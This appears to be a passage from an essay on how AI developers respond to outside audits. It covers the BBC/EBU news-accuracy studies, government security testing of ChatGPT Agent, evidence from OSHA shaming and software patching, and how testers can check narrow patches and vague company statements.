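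The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, have tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity on questions about the news. In the BBC's first study, published in February 2025, journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. A larger study by the two organisations, published in October 2025 with 22 broadcasters from 18 countries, found significant problems in 45% of the answers. Gemini did far worse than the others, with significant problems in 76% of its answers.

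The second study used many more languages and markers, so the fall from 51% to 45% doesn't measure improvement. A narrower comparison of the BBC's own results in the two rounds found some progress. But the first study named all four assistants, and the researchers didn't follow any unnamed ones for comparison, so the progress may have had nothing to do with the BBC. Gemini's result suggests that Google hadn't solved the problem by the second round, despite Gemini being named in February.

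### Fixes after private reports

Developers also fix failures the public has never heard of. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits two government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with work on capabilities and biological safeguards that "led to concrete improvements in our systems", but doesn't specify the improvements.

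OpenAI had described one case in more detail in September 2025. CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. That is much faster than any of the companies responded to Gender Shades.

The comparison isn't fair, though. A security weakness of this kind can have a definite fix, like an ordinary software bug, and OpenAI had an urgent reason to make one. The testers were also government bodies that OpenAI had chosen to work with, whereas a stranger who emails a company about a jailbreak may get only an automatic reply.

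Private reports also leave a biased public record, because OpenAI can publicise the ones that led to quick repairs while the ones it ignored or couldn't fix stay private. Outsiders can't calculate what share of reports led to a fix without knowing how many there were. The two institutes could publish that share each year without describing any attacks. They could also state whether they had retested each fix, since the evidence for the fixes comes mainly from OpenAI itself.

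### Evidence from workplaces and software

Research on other industries has much larger samples. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about workplaces that had broken safety rules and faced fines above a certain amount. Workplaces just above and just below the cutoff were otherwise very similar, so in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) Matthew Johnson could compare how other employers reacted to each.

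After a press release, nearby workplaces in the same industry complied better with the rules and had fewer injuries. Johnson estimates that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

If AI companies react in the same way, naming one of them could improve the others. Comparing target and non-target companies would then underestimate the effect, because both groups would have changed. Amazon's 2018 results give reason to doubt this, since its software still misjudged almost a third of darker-skinned women six months after Gender Shades was widely reported. OSHA could also send inspectors to the neighbours next, whereas an AI developer that reads a charity's report about a competitor risks only some loss of reputation, and many developers know that the charity may never test them.

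Software is a closer comparison to AI. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that once a security flaw became public, the vendor was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment as it had been before.

If a vendor under no pressure releases patches at a constant rate of 0.1 per month, half of the flaws would remain unpatched after about seven months. At two and a half times that rate, half would remain after less than three months.

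Researchers can't assign flaws to publication at random, so the flaws that become public may differ from the rest. The study accounts for some differences, such as severity. A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that publishing a software flaw alerts attackers, which puts the vendor's customers in more danger. Publishing a jailbreak does the same, but publishing most false answers threatens only the developer's reputation. The study therefore supports deadlines for jailbreaks better than it supports naming chatbots that repeat propaganda.

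### Narrow patches, objections and silence

Many developers respond to a report without making any change that a retest with unseen prompts would detect. A narrow patch, which fixes only the reported prompts, is the hardest of these responses to recognise because the original failure disappears. When NPR asked Google about its test of foreign propaganda, the company said the queries were rare and that it had already updated some of the responses. If the queries are as rare as Google says, updating those responses helps very few people.

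In March 2025, Copilot stopped directly quoting a network of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites called Pravda. It then began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform, The Decoder reports. A retest that checked only for links to the websites would have shown the problem as fixed. The tester needed to check whether Copilot still repeated the network's stories, and in August 2025 it repeated one, a fabricated quotation from a Moldovan politician.

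Other developers deny that the test was fair. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of its election study through an API, which lets software send prompts directly to the model, and that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active there. IFPG answered that it had compared the API with the website and found similar results. Publishing that comparison would let readers judge the dispute themselves.

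If a tester uses the API in October and retests on the website in January, Claude's score could improve just because the website has extra safeguards. The tester should use the same route both times, or both routes each time.

Microsoft told NPR that it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Its statement gave no figures, so readers can't tell how large the improvement was or whether it came before or after the October data. IFPG is continuing its study, so it can ask Copilot the same kinds of questions again and compare any change with changes in the other six products. Meta's response to NPR's propaganda test was even vaguer. The company described its protections in general terms and said that "this work will never be done". A tester can't check a statement like that, and should ask the company which of the failed answers it expects to change.

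Some companies limit access to the product. In June 2020, during protests against racism in American policing, IBM stopped offering its face-recognition software, and Microsoft and Amazon said they would suspend sales to the police in some form. These decisions came more than two years after Gender Shades, so the protests were probably the more immediate cause, but campaigners had been citing the audit to demand such restrictions. Withdrawing a faulty product protects people better than improving its score by a few points, but it also prevents outsiders from testing the product, which is a problem if the company keeps using it internally or sells it under another name.

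SpaceXAI and Yandex didn't respond to NPR. A company may still fix a failure without answering the tester. Face++ released a better version, although the auditors knew of little public reaction from it. Testers should therefore retest the silent companies' products along with the others, and wait for the results before accusing those companies of doing nothing.
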